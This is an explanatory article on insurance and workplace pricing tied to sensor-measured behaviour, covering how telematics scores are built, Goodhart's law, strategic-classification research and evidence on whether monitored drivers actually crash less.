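# AI systems that price people by their behaviour, and how people game them

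## How a sensor reading becomes a price

Behaviour-contingent pricing means setting a premium, a reward or a wage according to what sensors record a person doing. Car insurers apply it to driving, life and health insurers to exercise, and some employers to work at a computer. Its use in driving goes back to 1998, when the American insurer Progressive began offering its Snapshot programme, according to Heller and DeLong (2021) in *Watch Where You're Going*, a paper for the Consumer Federation of America. Insurers use the word "telematics" for the recording of driving, whether by a plug-in device, the driver's phone or the car itself.

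An insurer relies on a stream of readings from a cheap sensor because it cannot watch the customer drive. Turning those readings into a premium takes several steps, which are easiest to follow for a single trip.

### One trip to work

A driver commutes with a phone in the cup holder, running an insurer's app. The phone's accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration along three axes, produces readings many times a second. The phone can lie at any angle, so software must first work out which way the car is pointing. *Telematics in Auto Insurance*, a set of slides by Madden, chief scientist of the vendor Cambridge Mobile Telematics, lists the steps in order: collect the data, correct for time and orientation, extract the risky events, and match the trip to a map. A gyroscope, which senses rotation, helps detect when someone is holding the phone. GPS supplies the route and the speed limits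 along it.

Next, a rule turns readings into events. The best-known event is the hard brake, which the simplest rule records when deceleration passes a threshold. Madden's slides use 0.3 g, three tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. A car braking at that rate loses about 6.6 mph every second and stops from 30 mph in about four and a half seconds. Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You*, an investigation of the ten largest US car insurers in 2021, reports that six companies disclosed a threshold, all between 6 and 10 mph per second. When the magazine's testers slowed by 6.6 mph in one second on a track, it felt to them like a normal stop at a red light with another car behind. A passenger may therefore not notice braking that an insurer records as hard.

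Nationwide, one of the six, answered that a driver needs more such events than average before the score gets much worse. The next step is therefore to calculate a rate by dividing events by distance. Madden's slides cite research by the economists Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller for the figure that a driver with more than eight hard brakes in 500 miles is 73 per cent more likely to have a crash. The figure describes an association. People who often brake hard tend to follow too closely or look away from the road, and the braking is a symptom of those habits.

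The rates then go into a scoring rule, the formula or trained model that combines them into one number. Madden describes a generalised linear model, a form of regression long standard in insurance, which the company fitted to past at-fault claims. Such a model usually has this shape:

expected claims = exp(a + b₁ × hard brakes per 100 miles + b₂ × phone use per 100 miles + …)

Fitting the model gives the values of a, b₁ and b₂. Suppose b₁ is 0.1, an invented figure. A driver with two hard brakes per 100 miles then has expected claims 22 per cent higher than an otherwise identical driver with none. If she cuts her hard brakes to one per 100 miles, the forecast falls by nearly 10 per cent, however she lowered the count.

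The predictive power of such models can be measured by "lift", which is how far claim rates differ between the drivers a model ranks as risky and those it ranks as safe. On data not used to fit the models, Madden reports a lift in claim frequency of 2.75 from braking alone, 1.75 from phone movement alone and 3.4 from the two together. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the differences are large, which is why insurers pay for the data.

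Finally, the insurer converts the forecast into a score, often a mark out of 100 that the customer can see in the app, and the score into a discount or a surcharge. Drivers who join an optional programme typically get 10 or 15 per cent off at once, according to Consumers' Checkbook, an American consumer organisation, and good drivers may later get as much as 30 or 40 per cent off. Consumer Reports found that in some states Allstate, Geico, Progressive and Travelers could also raise premiums for customers who drove badly. Even the most forthcoming of the ten insurers would generally not disclose how much weight the formula gives each behaviour, though the carmaker Tesla publishes the formula for its driving score.

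### Steps and keystrokes

Step counts can affect a price in a similar way. Vitality, a scheme that the South African insurer Discovery runs in several countries, tracks a British member's activity through a watch or the phone's accelerometer and location tracker. Members earn 3 points for 7,000 steps in a day, 5 for 10,000 and 8 for 12,500, or they can earn points for time at a raised heart rate instead. Vitality counts only the highest-scoring activity each day, up to a maximum of 8 activity points a day and 40 a week. Points raise a member's status from Bronze to Silver, Gold and then Platinum, and on some plans a higher status reduces the annual increase in the premium.

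Software that monitors office work starts by recording key presses and mouse movements. A simple version counts each minute with any input as active, then divides the active minutes by the length of the shift. That percentage, alone or combined with a record of which programs were open, becomes a productivity score that a manager or an automatic rule uses to determine pay or discipline.

| Link | Car insurance | Step scheme | Monitored desk work |
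|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Acceleration of the phone or car | Movement of the phone or wrist | Key presses, mouse movements |
| Event | Hard brake | Step | Active minute |
| Rate | Hard brakes per 100 miles | Steps per day | Active share of the shift |
| Score | Driving score | Points and status | Productivity score |
| Price | Discount or surcharge | Rewards, smaller premium increase | Bonus, paid hours, the job itself |

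Trained models do only part of this work. They help detect events in the car by distinguishing braking from someone picking up the phone, and by estimating whether the phone's owner was driving. Consumer Reports found that apps without a separate device in the car often cannot tell whether the owner was driving, and may mark a customer down for a trip in someone else's car. A model trained on past claims also sets the weights, but the threshold for a hard brake is a fixed number that somebody chose. The discount may come from a simple table of score bands or from another model that also uses the other details of the policy. Models can also search the records for signs of cheating, such as a commuter's phone that stops recording trips on working days.

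In Vitality's scheme, fixed and public rules determine almost everything after the step count. Any machine learning happens inside the phone or watch, where software identifies which wrist movements were steps. All of this can be called "AI" only loosely, because much of it is regression and arithmetic.

### Target, proxy and score

The target is the outcome the payer cares about, which for a car insurer is fewer and cheaper crashes. Most people crash rarely, so a few months without a crash is little evidence of how carefully someone drives. The insurer therefore measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the target, such as hard braking or phone use. A scoring rule turns one or more proxies into a number called the score, and the price depends only on the score.

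The proxy can differ from the target on any trip. According to Consumers' Checkbook, Progressive concedes on its website that its technology cannot recognise defensive driving, such as sudden braking to avoid an animal or a pedestrian. The accelerometer can record the same data for a driver who brakes suddenly for a child and one who brakes suddenly after looking up late from a text message.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the cost or cannot see the carelessness. For example, a fully insured driver may tailgate a lorry because the insurer would pay for any damage and cannot see how closely the driver is following. Telematics is partly a response to this old problem, because it lets insurers detect some kinds of carelessness before they lead to a claim.

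Selection is a difference in scores or outcomes that arises from who chose to take part. If careful drivers expect a discount and sign up while careless ones stay away, customers with the app will crash less than customers without it, even if nobody has changed how they drive. Madden quotes a finding from Discovery's car insurance arm that customers who stay in its rewards programme, Vitality Drive, have a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) 25 per cent lower than those who leave. Drivers with poor scores earn little and have the most reason to leave, so the figure doesn't prove that the programme made anyone safer. Researchers with one US insurer's records have since tried to separate selection from changes in driving.

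### Who uses these prices

Car insurance is the most developed of the three settings. Large US insurers most often score miles driven, hard braking, time of day and phone use, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *What Information Do Auto Insurers Use in Telematics Programs* (2021). All ten of the largest insurers used hard braking, and all but USAA, which serves military families, used time of day. Some also score speed, acceleration or cornering. Heller and DeLong report that Progressive put the average saving from its Snapshot program at $146 every six months, while about a fifth of Snapshot users saw their rates go up.

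These policies are now common. In the United States, 20 per cent of customers have one, according to *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026), a survey by the consumer-research company JD Power. The share is 30 per cent among recent shoppers and 34 per cent among people buying from a new insurer. All 12,437 respondents had asked a rival insurer for a quote in the previous six months, so the 20 per cent may not hold for drivers who never shop around. In Italy, the insurance regulator IVASS (2025) reports that 17.8 per cent of motor liability policies signed in the last quarter of 2024 came with a black box, which records distance and driving style and lowers the premium.

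In life and health insurance, the sums per day are smaller and the relationship lasts longer. A life insurer wants its customers to live longer, or at least to keep paying premiums for longer, and step counts are a distant proxy for that. Discovery counts just under 12 million people in Vitality outside China and more than 35 million covered by its Chinese partner, Ping An Health Insurance, but these totals include many people whose premiums don't depend on their steps. Discovery also says that its engaged life insurance clients live six years longer on average than clients who don't engage, but this comparison is highly vulnerable to selection bias because people in poor health walk less.

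Employers run similar schemes, sometimes through the same companies. At the University of Southern California, employees earn 5 points for 5,000 steps or for 15 minutes at 60 per cent of maximum heart rate, up to 15 points a day, according to USC's *Vitality FAQ 2024* (2024). Wellness programmes are common among large American employers, but most do not price behaviour in the strict sense. In *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey*, Claxton, Rae and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,862 employers for the health-research organisation KFF. Among firms with 200 or more workers that offer health benefits, 83 per cent had a programme to help people stop smoking, lose weight or change their habits. Of those firms, 46 per cent offered an incentive for taking part in the programme or finishing it.

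Fewer employers pay for a measured result. Claxton and colleagues found that 21 per cent of firms offering biometric screening, a medical check of things like blood pressure and cholesterol, attached rewards or penalties to the readings. Fewer still use sensors. In KFF's *2023 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2023), 10 per cent of firms that offer health benefits and have 50 or more workers collected data from workers' apps or wearable devices, about the same as in 2019. Questionnaires and blood tests still matter more in American workplaces than step counters, though step counters get most of the publicity.

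Monitored work has the highest stakes of the three, because the score can decide wages, shifts and dismissal. It also leaves people the least choice. A driver who dislikes the app can usually buy an ordinary policy at an ordinary price, while an employee who dislikes the keystroke logger may have to find another job. The employer's target is useful work, which is hard to define even for someone at the next desk, so the gap between target and proxy tends to be wider than in car insurance. It is also harder to establish how many people are scored at work than how many are scored while driving, because insurers report to regulators and employers mostly don't have to.

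### Other personalised prices

Insurers charged different people different prices long before they had sensors. Heller and DeLong list age, gender, marital status, postcode, occupation, education and credit score among the factors in American car insurance. These may predict claims, but a 19-year-old who drives perfectly for a year gets no credit for it through the age factor. The traditional formula also includes past accidents and speeding tickets, which do respond to conduct, but slowly and only after a crash or an encounter with the police.

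Some personalised prices instead follow the seller's estimate of what a customer is willing to pay. Two drivers with the same risk may get different renewal quotes because one has never compared prices and the insurer expects that to continue. That driver can lower the price by shopping around, but this does not make a crash less likely. Behaviour-contingent pricing differs because the seller wants customers to change their behaviour in response to the price. A price can reward such a change only if it depends on behaviour, but this also gives people a reason to try to improve the score without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure.

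The line between behaviour and fixed traits is not always clear. When someone drives is a behaviour, and the insurance industry cites government data on drowsy driving to justify charging for it. But night-shift workers can change their hours only by changing jobs, so for them it works much like a postcode. Douglas Heller, of the Consumer Federation of America, made this objection to Consumer Reports and added that such jobs fall disproportionately to people of colour. In a 2019 survey that the magazine cites, half of Americans thought it at least somewhat fair to price on hard braking and sharp turns, but fewer than a third thought the same of time of day. California lets insurers use only one telematics measure, mileage.

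## Why paying for a measure can spoil it

A driver's rate of hard braking can be a good guide to risk while the driver has no reason to think about it. Once a discount depends on that rate, it may become a worse guide. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, which dates from 1975, Goodhart (1984) described the trouble that followed when the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach in 1971. He concluded that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is a later paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, the target is the proxy or the score that people try to hit.

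Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities which depend heavily on the institutions of the time. For example, an insurer may fit its formula to drivers whose premiums did not depend on braking, and among those drivers hard braking really does go with crashes. When the insurer then starts paying for soft braking, some drivers find ways to brake softly while still looking at their phones.

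Improvement raises the score and brings a matching gain in the target, while gaming raises the score without that gain. Many drivers who respond to a discount will do some of both, and the insurer sees only the total rise in their scores.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Some failures happen without anyone trying to beat the system. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

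Regressional failure comes from noise. An insurer that gives its best discount to the month's top scorers picks some drivers because they are safe and others because they were lucky enough to meet little traffic. If luck accounts for half the variation in monthly scores, a driver who scores 20 points above average is typically only 10 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest kind of failure to beat. The two views are compatible because an insurer that knows how noisy its scores are can shrink each one towards the average, which makes its forecasts right on average but does not reveal which drivers were lucky.

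Extremal failure happens at the far end of the scale, where the usual relationship no longer holds. Suppose researchers have found that people who walk 8,000 steps a day are healthier than people who walk 4,000. A life insurer that looks for members who record 40,000 steps will find postal workers, ultramarathon runners and people with faulty trackers, and the original finding is weak evidence about their health. Vitality pays nothing extra beyond 12,500 steps a day, so its rewards give members no reason to aim for 40,000.

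In causal failure, the payer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the outcome. Walking improves health, but good health also makes people walk more, so walking causes only part of the health difference between walkers and non-walkers. If an employer moves the staff car park half a mile from the office, everyone's step count will rise, but their health will improve by less than that difference would predict, even though nobody has cheated. The payer can also change the measure itself. If an insurer raises its threshold for a hard brake from 0.3 g to 0.4 g, its customers' records will improve even if they drive exactly as before.

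Adversarial failure requires another person with different goals. A driver might run the app on a careful morning commute and switch it off before driving home fast on Saturday night. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism with Campbell's law, which holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. They call it a "cobra effect" when the payer created the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that the British in colonial India offered money for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

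Only adversarial failure requires people to respond to the reward. Regressional and extremal failures are statistical effects of selecting people by their scores, and causal failure requires only that the payer intervene. An insurer's best-scoring customers can therefore crash more often than it forecast, even if none of them knows about the score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further pressure on the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is very large. Long tails favour the harmful form. Step counts could have such a tail, because a machine that rocks a phone all night can record a huge number of steps while the phone's owner sleeps.

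### A small model of gaming

A few lines of algebra show how much damage a person who responds to the reward can do. Suppose a driver can raise her score through real effort, such as leaving a longer gap to the car in front, or through gaming. Call the amount of real effort a and the amount of gaming g. Each unit of either adds one point to the score, and the insurer pays w for each point. Real effort costs her a²/2 in time and trouble, and gaming costs g²/(2k). Her net gain is:

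w(a + g) − a²/2 − g²/(2k)

The squares mean that the first unit of anything takes almost no effort and each further unit takes more than the one before. A larger k means that the same amount of gaming takes less effort.

She adds real effort until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. At level a, the next unit costs about a and earns w, so she stops at a = w. The next unit of gaming costs g/k, so she stops at g = kw. Her score rises by w + kw in total, and the real share of the rise is:

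w / (w + kw) = 1/(1 + k)

If gaming is hard, with k = 0.25, 80 per cent of the rise is real, compared with only 20 per cent if gaming is easy, with k = 4. These shares do not depend on the pay rate, so in this model a larger reward increases real improvement and gaming in the same proportion.

Her real effort is the same in both cases. Easy gaming does not make her drive worse here, because it does not make driving well any harder. If the two competed for the same time and attention, gaming could crowd out real effort. Economists study this problem in models where a person has several tasks.

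The damage lies in the waste. Suppose each unit of real effort is worth v to the insurer in avoided claims. The reward itself only moves money from the insurer to the driver, so it cancels out when the two are counted together. What remains is the value of the real effort minus the cost of both activities:

vw − w²/2 − kw²/2

The first term is the benefit from safer driving, the second is the cost of the real effort, and the third is the cost of the gaming. Raising the pay rate w slightly adds benefit at the rate v and cost at the rate (1 + k)w. These are equal at the best pay rate, w = v/(1 + k). The insurer should therefore pass on the full value of safer driving if there is no gaming, and pay less the easier gaming is.

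The table works this out for v = £10.

| Ease of gaming (k) | Real share of the rise | Best pay per point | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus if pay is £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (impossible) | 100% | £10 | £50 | £50 |
| 0.25 | 80% | £8 | £40 | £37.50 |
| 1 | 50% | £5 | £25 | £0 |
| 4 | 20% | £2 | £10 | −£150 |

An insurer that ignores gaming loses little when gaming is hard. But if gaming is easier than real effort, paying the full £10 is worse than having no scheme. At k = 4, the driver does £100 worth of safer driving but spends £50 on the effort and £200 on gaming.

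### When some people game better than others

So far every driver has had the same k. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) use quadratic costs like these and note that if everyone games equally well, all the scores shift by the same amount and predictions stay as good as before. The payer can subtract the shift. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) similarly show that a statistician who knows what manipulation costs can correct for it exactly, yet people keep manipulating because anyone who stops will fall behind. With k = 4 and pay of £4 a point, each driver adds 16 points by gaming at a cost of £32. If the insurer subtracts 16 points from everyone, the drivers end up with the scores they would have had without gaming, but each has spent £32.

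This changes when some people game the score better than others. For example, with no money at stake, a safe driver might score 70 and a risky driver 55, but the safe driver games badly (k = 0.25) and the risky driver games well (k = 4).

| Pay per point | Safe driver's score | Risky driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 70 | 55 |
| £2 | 72.5 | 65 |
| £4 | 75 | 75 |
| £6 | 77.5 | 85 |

At a discount of £4 a point, both drivers score 75, although their true levels are 74 and 59, including four points of real improvement each. If the insurer sees only the score, no correction to the formula can separate them, because a 75 may belong to either driver. At £6 a point, the risky driver gets the larger discount.

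*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gave this problem its name. In its model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if there were no reward, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. *Improving Information*, a set of slides by Frankel and Kartik, includes in gaming ability a person's skill at manipulation, how much they stand to gain and their willingness to cheat. A driver may therefore have high gaming ability because they are clever, poor or unscrupulous.

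*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a worked example to calculate how much gaming reduces the accuracy of prices. The payer wants each price to match the person's natural action and chooses how strongly prices respond to the score. People vary as much in gaming ability as in natural action, and the two are unrelated. If the payer fits its rule to data from before people started gaming, it chooses a response of 1. After people react, the score explains only half of the variation in natural action, and the prices are no more accurate than charging everyone the same. If the payer keeps refitting the rule until it stops changing, the response settles at 0.68. Prices are most accurate at a response of 0.59.

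Under their formula, the remaining error is about 32 per cent of the error from a uniform price when the response is 0.68, and 29 per cent when it is 0.59. In this example, most of the gain comes from accounting for the gaming, and much less from the final adjustment.

The failure can be much worse when the most heavily weighted behaviour is also the easiest to fake. Björkegren and colleagues simulated such a case, giving one behaviour thirty times the weight of each of the others. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people manipulated their behaviour and nearly 4,000 afterwards. They chose the numbers to show how a standard method can fail, so the increase is not an estimate of what a real insurer would see.

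### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists came to this problem through classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories such as "discount" and "no discount". People who train classifiers normally assume that future cases will resemble past ones, but that assumption fails when the cases are people who know the classifier's rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose its pupils, parents could buy many books and leave them unread.

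The model is a game in three steps. First, the payer announces a rule. Each person then sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change their data. Finally, the payer applies the rule to the resulting data and succeeds if the verdict matches what was true of the person before any change. People change their data only if a better verdict is worth more to them than the money or effort required.

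Suppose an insurer gives £100 off to anyone who scores 80, and gaming costs £10 a point. Drivers who start between 70 and 80 will game their way up to 80, and those below 70 will stay where they are. An insurer that expects this can require a score of 90 instead, which is worth reaching only for drivers who start above 80. The discount then goes to the drivers it was meant for, but one who starts at 82 has to spend £80 on gaming to collect £100. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden on people who already deserved a good result, and shows that one rule can affect two groups differently if one finds it more expensive to adapt.

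Whether the payer can find a good rule depends on the costs of gaming it. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is an amount set by the end point minus an amount set by the starting point, as with buying more books. They prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers did only a little gaming.

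*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that gaming hurts the payer's accuracy only when the person does not deserve the favourable label. If an insurer's threshold wrongly excludes a safe driver, and the driver games the measure to pass it, the insurer ends up classifying that driver correctly.

The original model also leaves out improvement, because it assumes that a person who changes the data stays the same underneath. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) and other recent work relax this assumption. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier result that a rule can bring about improvement only if some way of improving earns more per unit of effort than every way of gaming. This sounds harsher than the small model above, in which a driver always does some of both,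 but the two make different assumptions about effort. People put everything into the easiest method if each extra point takes the same effort as the last, but they use some of each method if the effort rises, because the first points from each are easy. Real drivers are probably closer to the second case, since leaving a little more room on the road takes almost no trouble.

### How well the assumptions hold

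These models assume that people know the rule and can work out the best response. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this on 100 people in the United States. Participants advised a relative on a college application that an AI system would evaluate. They saw a bar chart of the true weight of each part of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter, and divided ten hours of work among two or four parts. With equal weights, 21 of 27 people found the best split for two parts and 14 of 25 for four. With unequal weights, 5 of 24 found it for two parts and 1 of 24 for four, and on average people put too little time into the part that mattered most.

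Participants were paid a fixed hourly rate for a hypothetical task that took about five and a half minutes, so people with a real premium at stake might try harder. But drivers usually know less than these participants did, because most insurers do not publish their weights. Confusion does not necessarily protect the insurer. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse with confused people than with perfectly calculating ones, if mistakes cause more of the deserving than the undeserving to fall short of the bar.

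People will also game a score only if they care about the reward. Progressive's average Snapshot saving of $146 every six months comes to about 80 cents a day, and one more point on the score earns only a fraction of that. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a psychological reason to expect less gaming than the models predict. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so they may pass up gaming that would benefit them because the trouble feels greater than the reward. By the same reasoning, though, a driver who fears a surcharge may game harder than one who hopes for a discount of the same size. An employee whose job depends on the score has a much stronger motive than either driver.

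Finally, gaming has to be easy compared with improving, and the three settings probably differ a great deal in this. Braking more gently by looking further ahead takes a driver a few extra seconds. Walking 10,000 steps takes well over an hour, while handing the watch to a more active relative takes a moment. At a desk, tapping a key once a minute is much easier than doing useful work all day. This suggests a low k for some parts of driving and a high one for monitored work, although few researchers have measured the effort involved directly, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone users in Kenya.

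### When gaming carries information

The economist Michael Spence argued in his 1973 theory of signalling that a payer can still learn something from burdensome, useless effort. In the standard example, employers can learn from a degree even if the course taught nothing, as long as able students find it easier to finish. The general condition, known as single crossing, is that the people the payer wants to reward can raise the measure more easily than others can. As Frankel and Kartik explain, a payer can then work out everyone's true type from their behaviour, even though everyone is trying to look good.

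If the two drivers swap gaming abilities, so that the safe driver is the skilled gamer with k = 4 and the risky driver has k = 0.25, she scores 90 at £4 a point and the risky driver scores 60. The gap between them doubles from 15 points to 30. This could happen if gaming the score means reading the rules closely and planning trips around them, since conscientious people may be better at that and also crash less. It is less likely if gaming means deceiving the sensor. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, and a driver willing to cheat an insurer may also be careless about speed limits.

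Even where the signal works, gaming it doesn't prevent crashes. An insurer that only wants to predict claims may not mind, because its forecasts have become more accurate. But an insurer that offered the discount to make people drive more safely is still paying for effort that does nothing for road safety.

Some payers also want to learn about gaming ability. An employer, for example, might value someone who can work out how a system operates and get results from it. Frankel and Kartik allow for this by letting the payer care about a mixture of natural action and gaming ability. If the two are unrelated and manipulation is as easy as in their worked example, then once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of the mixture, the payer learns more by tying rewards more closely to the score than the repeatedly refitted rule does.

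## Safer driving, safer drivers or a better-looking score

Customers who use an insurer's device may score well because they drive more safely while the insurer is watching (improvement), because they were already safe drivers before they signed up (selection), or because they found ways to raise the score without driving more safely (gaming).

Safer driving and gaming both raise the score, and selection makes it high from the start, so the score alone can't distinguish the three. The insurer has to track claims, which the score is meant to predict. It also has to compare similar groups, either by following the same people with and without monitoring or by choosing at random whom to monitor. The table shows the pattern to expect if only one of the three is at work.

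| What happened | Scores | The same drivers' claims with and without monitoring | Claims compared with other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Rise | Lower with monitoring | Lower while monitored |
| Selection | High from the start | No difference | Lower throughout |
| Gaming | Rise | No difference | No difference |

Real programmes are likely to contain some of each, so the useful question is how much.

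### What counts as gaming

Hardt and colleagues described gaming as using methods that break no rule but give a person "an unintended advantage". This definition depends on what the payer intended and does not mention the target. Later researchers asked how each kind of effort affects the target.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, such as a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks. Cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark.

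The same reasoning applies to a driving score. Suppose an insurer gives one mark for braking and another for phone use. An hour of attentive driving adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour spent on a braking trick or on hiding phone use adds 3 points to the corresponding mark only. If the score is the braking mark alone, the braking trick adds 3 points and attentive driving adds 2, so the driver uses the trick. If the score is the average, attentive driving adds 2 points and either trick adds 1.5, so she drives attentively.

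Reweighting does not always work. If each trick added 5 points an hour, the driver could split the hour between them and gain 2.5 points on both marks. That beats attention on both, so no formula that rewards higher marks could make attention the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can bring about a chosen pattern of effort unless people can move that effort elsewhere and do better on the measured features. If some rule that rewards higher marks works, a simple weighted sum works too.

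Kleinberg and Raghavan let the evaluator decide which effort is valuable, and that decision is not always easy. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Advocates of testing want three of these, which are working harder, working more effectively and teaching more. Cheating is at the other end of the list, and reallocation, alignment and coaching are in between.

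Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, replace the evaluator's opinion with a question about cause and effect. They compare the target after people respond to a rule with what it would have been had they not responded:

improvement = average target with the response − average target without it

The rule produces improvement if the result is positive and gaming otherwise. Their example is a company that screens programmers by their contributions to open-source software. An applicant who contributes more to get the job has improved if contributing makes people better programmers. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the same behaviour changes only the applicant's record.

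Hard braking is largely a symptom of inattention, but Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a change in a symptom can also improve its cause, so paying for gentle braking can do more than produce gaming. People may find it easier to change a symptom by changing its cause. In their worked example, the score depends only on a symptom, but changing cause and symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone, so people do some of both. With one set of values that the example allows, the score rises by one unit and the target, which the score is meant to predict, rises by half a unit. Their definition counts any rise in the target as improvement, but a payer would also want to know that half of the rise in the score came without a matching rise in the target.

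They also prove that designing a rule that produces improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. The payer therefore needs an experiment, or something close to one, as well as data on which habits are associated with crashes.

### Claims during and after monitoring

The best evidence of this kind from car insurance comes from *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021). The paper uses the records of more than a million drivers from a large, unnamed American insurer. The records cover 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when the company introduced a monitoring programme.

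New customers could plug a device into the car for up to six months. They had until the end of the fifth month to build up about 100 to 150 days of monitored driving. The insurer told them that it tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but did not disclose the discount formula. Drivers got beeps and phone messages when they drove in ways that would count against them. They received an average discount of 4.6 per cent for joining, and a further adjustment at renewal that averaged about 7 per cent off and continued in later periods.

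Customers could go through monitoring only once, at the start, so Jin and Vasserman could compare each customer's claims with the device and, six months later, without it. If people drive more safely while the insurer watches, their claims should rise after the device is removed.

Claims can also rise for other reasons, such as a bad winter. Jin and Vasserman therefore subtract the change over the same periods among customers who were never monitored, a method called difference-in-differences. The averages below are liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months. They come from the simplest version of the calculation, before adjusting for the kinds of people in each group.

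| | First period | Later periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in the first period | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Never monitored | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| Gap | 13 | 5 | 8 |

After adjustment for the driver's characteristics, the level of cover, the state and the date, there were 9 fewer claims per 1,000 during monitoring than after it, a difference of 23 per cent. The device was active for an average of only 142 days of the first period, and scaling the effect up to a fully monitored period gives 29.5 per cent. The paper's abstract rounds this to "30 per cent safer", and the current abstract gives the same figure. NBER's plain-language summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), presents the 30 per cent as the drop that occurred, but the recorded drop was 23 per cent.

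The table also reflects selection. Drivers who had used the device still made fewer claims than the others after monitoring ended. In a separate comparison for the first period alone, monitored drivers had 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. Safer driving under monitoring accounts for 9 of the 14, or 64 per cent. The other 36 per cent comes from differences between the drivers that the insurer's usual rating factors had missed.

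The scores also reflected such differences. In the first period after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of drivers made 60 per cent fewer claims than customers who had never joined, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40 per cent more. With other factors held constant, a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29 per cent more claims. So the insurer learned something lasting about its customers, even though they drove more carefully while they were monitored.

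The model of gaming in the previous section suggests how this is possible. If everybody raises their score by a similar amount, the ranking stays much the same. Jin and Vasserman found no systematic differences in the size of the effect between kinds of customers.

### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that claims in the two groups would have moved in parallel without monitoring. Researchers normally check this in the years before a programme starts, but the insurer had no claims records for people who were not yet its customers. Jin and Vasserman instead repeated the calculation for later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no difference between the groups.

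The study counted only liability claims, which arise from accidents involving at least one other party. A driver who scrapes a wall may pay for the repair without filing a claim, but the owner of another damaged car will usually want money. Liability claims are therefore much harder to manipulate than the score. They are also rare. Among 1,000 drivers, luck alone could easily change the number of claims by six or more, which is almost as large as the effect, so the main comparison used about 755,000 drivers per period.

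Jin and Vasserman attach two main caveats. First, drivers were careful because they wanted to look like good risks at renewal, and paying them directly for careful driving might have a larger or smaller effect. Second, the estimate applies to people who chose monitoring. Those who refused may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect would probably be smaller if an insurer monitored everyone. The study also cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of knowing that somebody is watching.

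### How much of it was gaming

Claims fell, so at least some of the changes drivers made did make their driving safer. An insurer could not have known this from its scores alone.

But the benefit ended when the device was removed. Drivers evidently knew how to drive more safely and stopped doing so. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored, and they list the effort of driving carefully as a possible reason, along with privacy and hassle. If people find careful driving a nuisance, they will stop once it no longer earns them anything.

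Some drivers may still have gamed the score. The insurer had no scores for the months without a device, so Jin and Vasserman could not compare a rise in the score with the fall in claims. The claims figures could be the same whether half of the rise was fake or all of it was genuine.

Some drivers also seem to have managed what the insurer saw. Of those who started monitoring, 27 per cent did not finish, and 97 per cent of these dropouts left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect and charged nothing for leaving. Anyone who left later received the largest surcharge. Drivers could therefore see their likely result and withdraw if they disliked it, which raises the average score of those who remain without making anybody safer. The dropouts made only 4 per cent fewer claims than people who never joined, which fits this account.

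Jin and Vasserman count the dropouts as unmonitored. They acknowledge that this could make the programme look more effective than it was, if some people left because they found they could not change their driving. However, their estimate of the effect of a full monitoring period was larger when they included everyone who had started.

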